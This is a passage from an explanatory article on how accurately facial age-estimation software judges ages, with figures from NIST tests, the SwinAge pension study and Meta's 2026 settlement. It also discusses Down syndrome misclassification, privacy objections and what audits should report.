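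The margin of a tenth cuts the share of under-18s judged to be adults from 5.7% to about 2%, and the share of people aged 60 or over judged to be younger from 21.4% to 3.6%, but it does so by leaving some people undecided. The 17.8% of people aged 60 or over with estimates between 54 and 60 would now have to prove their age with documents. So would everyone over 60 with an estimate between 60 and 66, who would have passed under the exact rule. Athar and colleagues report that the margins leave between 1% and 9% of records undecided when people of all ages are counted together, but among people over 60 the six-year margin leaves at least 17.8% undecided.

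The last column shows what can happen when an operator sets a target for only one of the two mistakes. SwinAge underestimates the ages of older people, so few people under 60 get an estimate above 60. A narrow margin therefore meets the 1% target, but one senior in nine still falls below the cutoff. Athar and colleagues also chose these margins on the same test images they used for scoring, so the figures in that column are somewhat optimistic.

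Each rate in the table is an average over everyone on one side of the age limit, including people the program could hardly get wrong. The 5.7% covers babies as well as 17-year-olds. If the under-18s in the test were spread evenly by age, and nearly all the mistakes involved 14- to 17-year-olds, SwinAge judged about a quarter of that age group to be adults.

Athar and colleagues say that when SwinAge flags a person's record, the person learns that someone will check it by hand, can contest the flag before a supervisor, and stays enrolled in the meantime. These safeguards matter because most flags at the pension age would probably be wrong. Suppose 5% of people who claim to be over 60 are younger. Even if the program caught all of them, about four in five people it flagged under the exact rule would be telling the truth. A rule that flags only gaps of ten years or more between declared and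 estimated age would be much less burdensome. It flagged 1.5% of the test records, compared with 19.5% for gaps of five years or more.

### A challenge age above the limit

Shops and websites can set a "challenge age" above the minimum age. For example, they can accept anyone who appears to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for further proof that they are over 18. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual further checks as a document scan, a credit card, a query to the person's mobile network or a digital identity wallet. An adult who looks younger than the challenge age is therefore delayed rather than refused, provided that they have one of these.

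In NIST's August 2025 results, the median program passes 7.8% of 17-year-olds when the challenge age is 25 and 2.3% when it is 28. For 14-year-olds, the share falls from 1.7% to 0.3%. Where the legal limit is 21, as it is for alcohol in the United States, the challenge age has to be higher to give the same protection, because at 28 the median program still passes 7.4% of 20-year-olds.

The best results have improved since. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 a new program from Dermalog had the lowest rate, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. This is evidently the rate for 17-year-olds, because the 2024 figures Biometric Update published under the same heading match NIST's results for that age. The lowest rate in 2024 was 4.7%. Dermalog's two programs in the 2025 results passed 13.4% and 15.2% of 17-year-olds, so the company has cut its rate to about an eighth of what it was.

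Those figures come from well-lit office portraits. In 2024, the lowest rate on webcam pictures from border crossings was 13.0%, nearly three times the lowest rate on the portraits. Pictures people take at home may be more like the webcam pictures.

The average can also hide large differences between groups. Neurotechnology's first program classified 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa as 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. With its second program, the rate for boys born in West Africa fell to 10%, but the rate for boys born in East Asia rose from 36% to 37%.

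Raising the challenge age protects more minors but delays more adults. Hanaoka and colleagues averaged the share of minors who pass, using ages 13 to 17 and giving the younger ages less weight. They also averaged the share of adults challenged, using ages 18 to 71 and weighting every age equally. The table lists the average for minors first and the average for adults second. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that always gives the correct age.

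| Program | Challenge age 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 2.1% / 6.9% | 0.3% / 12.6% | 0.1% / 19.0% | 0.1% / 25.5% |
| Yoti 001 | 6.9% / 4.7% | 2.9% / 8.2% | 1.1% / 13.7% | 0.3% / 19.9% |
| Viante 000 | 37.0% / 0.6% | 12.8% / 3.6% | 2.5% / 10.5% | 0.3% / 18.8% |
| Perfect program | 0% / 7.4% | 0% / 13.0% | 0% / 18.5% | 0% / 24.1% |

Regula's program challenges almost exactly as many adults as a perfect program would. With a challenge age of 25, even a perfect program has to challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, and those seven ages make up 13% of the 54 in the average. Viante's program looks more convenient only because it mistakes many young adults and many minors for people over 25.

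Better software can make a lower challenge age safe, though it can't reduce the delay at a given challenge age much further. With a challenge age of 22, Regula's program passes fewer minors than Yoti's first program does at 25, and it also challenges fewer adults.

### Error limits in Meta's settlement

In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court entered the judgment on 26 August, so the settlement's deadlines run from 27 August. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) reproduces the settlement's main clauses. Within a year, Meta must apply some form of age check to every Facebook and Instagram user in the places covered, which include every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas.

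The settlement limits how many minors these checks may judge to be adults, with separate limits for two age ranges.

| Kind of check | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

EFF's summary gives 3% and 10% as the final limits for both kinds of check, but the clause itself sets the limit for Meta's own methods at 5% for ages 13 to 15. The limits exclude cases where someone deliberately circumvents the check, and Meta must have its methods tested every year.

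Setting limits by age is better than using a single average, in which good results for 13-year-olds could offset poor ones for 17-year-olds. The limits also look achievable with a large enough buffer. With a challenge age of 25, at least 20 of the 33 programs in NIST's August 2025 results would have met both of the stricter limits on the immigration-office portraits, assuming they pass no more 13-year-olds than 14-year-olds.

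Without a buffer, no program could come close. Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve with no bias and average two years, which is about the best in those results for ages 13 to 16. With a cutoff at exactly 18, it would classify 35% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 9% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. To reduce the first figure to 10%, Meta would have to raise the cutoff to about 20.3. Three quarters of 18-year-olds and nearly half of 20-year-olds would then fall below it.

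The settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may wrongly hold back. EFF objects to this, and the calculation suggests that the objection has merit, at least for young adults. Meta can avoid much of the problem by combining methods. It may use its own models of user behaviour and must consider age signals from Apple's and Google's systems, so it need not rely on a face estimate alone. But the settlement penalises Meta for passing too many minors, not for holding back too many adults.

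An adult judged to be 13 to 17 gets a teenager's account. By default, that account limits use to two hours a day across both services, not counting long videos, and allows only messaging between midnight and 6 a.m. It also hides some content. A teenager can have the limits relaxed by linking the account to a parent's, but this option is little help to a 30-year-old who has been misjudged. The adult can appeal instead. Meta must make the appeal process easy to find and give a decision, with a reason, in a timely manner, though the clause doesn't specify a number of days.

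Mistakes at the lower age limit are more serious because Meta must delete the accounts of users under 13. A 13-year-old judged to be 12 loses their account, whereas judging a 17-year-old to be 18 gives them an adult account.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that British rules require services with pornography to ensure that children don't normally encounter it. The regulator, Ofcom, requires "highly effective" checks, so ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count. The rules list methods that can qualify, including face estimates, credit cards and digital identity services.

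Rijo reports that, according to Ofcom, current methods distinguish adults from minors reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom adds that face estimates are less accurate at younger ages. NIST's figures support the claim about telling 14 from 16 better than the claim about younger ages. Regula's program had a smaller average error at ages 13 to 16 than at 18 to 24 on the same kind of photograph. But an error of two years is as large as the gap between 14 and 16, so even the best programs will often confuse the two ages.

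The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms list five criteria for age checks: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Accuracy here means how precisely a method places a person above or below an age limit, or within an age range. This is closer to recall than to an average error in years. According to Lueks and colleagues, the criteria have no numerical limits. The guidelines recommend age checks for risky services but do not make them a general legal duty.

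Australia has had a minimum age of 16 for social media since 10 December 2025. This limit is much harder to enforce with face estimates than a limit of 18. With the same two-year average error and a cut at exactly 16, about 42% of 15-year-olds would pass and about 42% of 16-year-olds would fail. To pass only 10% of 15-year-olds, a platform would need a challenge age of nearly 19, and about four in five 16-year-olds would then have to prove their age some other way. They would have fewer ways to do so than adults, who can use a credit card, for example.

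This calculation assumes good photographs and doesn't cover the other methods that platforms use. Error rates from the platforms for each year of age would be much better evidence of how the Australian rule works.

### Adults with Down syndrome in children's bands

Some adults may be blocked whatever their age. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial tools, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Clarifai. They collected 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome from the web, 130 of them with a known age, and compared the results with those for 200 photographs of other people from the UTKFace dataset.

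People with Down syndrome were at no disadvantage in overall accuracy. Rekognition was right for 52% of them and 45% of the others, and Clarifai's tool for 48% and 49%. But the errors differed greatly between the two groups. Clarifai's tool placed some people with Down syndrome who were in their twenties and thirties in the 3 to 9 or 10 to 19 range, and some who were in their forties in the 10 to 19 range. In the comparison group, its typical mistake was to place people in their fifties and sixties in the 20 to 39 range.

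An accuracy figure counts every wrong age band as one error, even though the consequences differ. A 60-year-old man mistaken for 35 keeps his access to everything, but a 30-year-old woman mistaken for a child of eight would lose that access, and under a rule like Meta's she could lose her account.

The two groups also differed in age, which makes the comparison of overall accuracy less reassuring. Nobody with Down syndrome in the test was over 59, while the comparison group included people up to 85, and both tools judged the ages of these older people poorly. At equal ages, the tools may well have been less accurate for people with Down syndrome. The study had only 130 pictures of people with Down syndrome, too few to estimate how often an adult would be placed in a child's band, but it does show that this happens. A challenge age of 25 or higher would not help a 45-year-old whom a program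 takes for a teenager. Such a person needs another way to prove their age, and may need it every time.

### Who is spared a document?

The best argument for face estimates is that most adults can prove their age without handing over a document. The program needs one photograph, does not need the person's identity, and can delete the picture immediately. NIST introduced its 2024 results by describing face estimation as a potential way to control access without compromising privacy. A typed date of birth is even less intrusive, but according to Rijo, regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States no longer accept it as sufficient.

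According to NIST's figures, with a challenge age of 25 and an accurate program, about 87% of people aged 18 to 71 would pass on the face estimate alone. Nearly all of the remaining 13% are between 18 and 24. The check adds a step for them, because they still have to produce the document or card that the face estimate was meant to replace. Those without a suitable document may lose access completely, even if they look their age.

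EFF objects to the checks even when they work, because everyone, including adults, has to submit to them, which it says threatens anonymity online. It also criticizes the loose wording on deletion in Meta's settlement, under which data collected for an age check must be queued for deletion immediately but need only be deleted within a "reasonable period of time". In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the settlement's new tools for families but called the age checks invasive and warned of risks to privacy and free expression.

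A more accurate program would let a service use a lower challenge age and so wrongly challenge fewer adults. It would not resolve the objection about anonymity, and whether photographs are deleted after the estimate would still depend on the operator.

### What an audit should publish

An international standard, ISO/IEC 27566, now covers age checks. According to Athar and colleagues, its first part calls for false positive and false negative rates, a comparison of errors across demographic groups, and the time a check takes. The third part is about comparing systems. McConvey (2026), in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis*, reports that it entered public draft in September 2026 and covers systems that verify, estimate or infer age.

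For a service with a legal age limit, the most useful table gives the share of people at each year of age who pass at the threshold the service uses. NIST (2026) publishes something close to this in its report card for each program. The card plots the share of people of one age whom the program judges to be above another age, and breaks the results down by sex and region of birth. It also gives the share of photographs the program could not process, which belongs in any audit because a person whose photograph fails has to find another way to get access. Jumio's program failed on 4.3% of border photographs but only 0.2% of immigration-office portraits.

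An operator should also publish its rule for uncertain cases and how many people of each age that rule sends to a further check. Otherwise it could report very few errors by deciding very few cases. Athar and colleagues add that the operator should state whether it chose the margin on separate data or on the test set. If it also published how many people appealed and how many succeeded, readers would see some of the mistakes that a test on stored photographs misses.

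Any overall figure should be reported with the weight given to each age, because NIST's rankings change with those weights, as well as with demographics, image resolution and the challenge age (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*). A single fairness score can also mislead. NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same error rate and rises as the rates diverge. For 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, Hangzhuo AIlu's program has one of the lowest scores, 0.15, because it wrongly judged many boys from every region, between 34% and 68%, to be 25 or older. Regula's program scores 0.66, although it made this error for no more than about 3% of boys from any region. An audit should therefore report each group's error rate beside any summary of how equal the rates are.

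Some of the declared dates of birth used for SwinAge's labels may be false, so Athar and colleagues suggest reporting results separately by how each date was established.

Finally, the test needs enough people in each group. SwinAge's test set had 42 photographs of 26 transgender people, which Athar and colleagues considered too few to report results for. Even if a program made no mistakes on 26 people, its true error rate could be as high as 11%. Checking a limit like the 3% in Meta's settlement requires far more people. A program that makes no mistakes on 100 people aged 13 to 15 could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Measuring a rate near 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 people in every group the auditor wants to compare.
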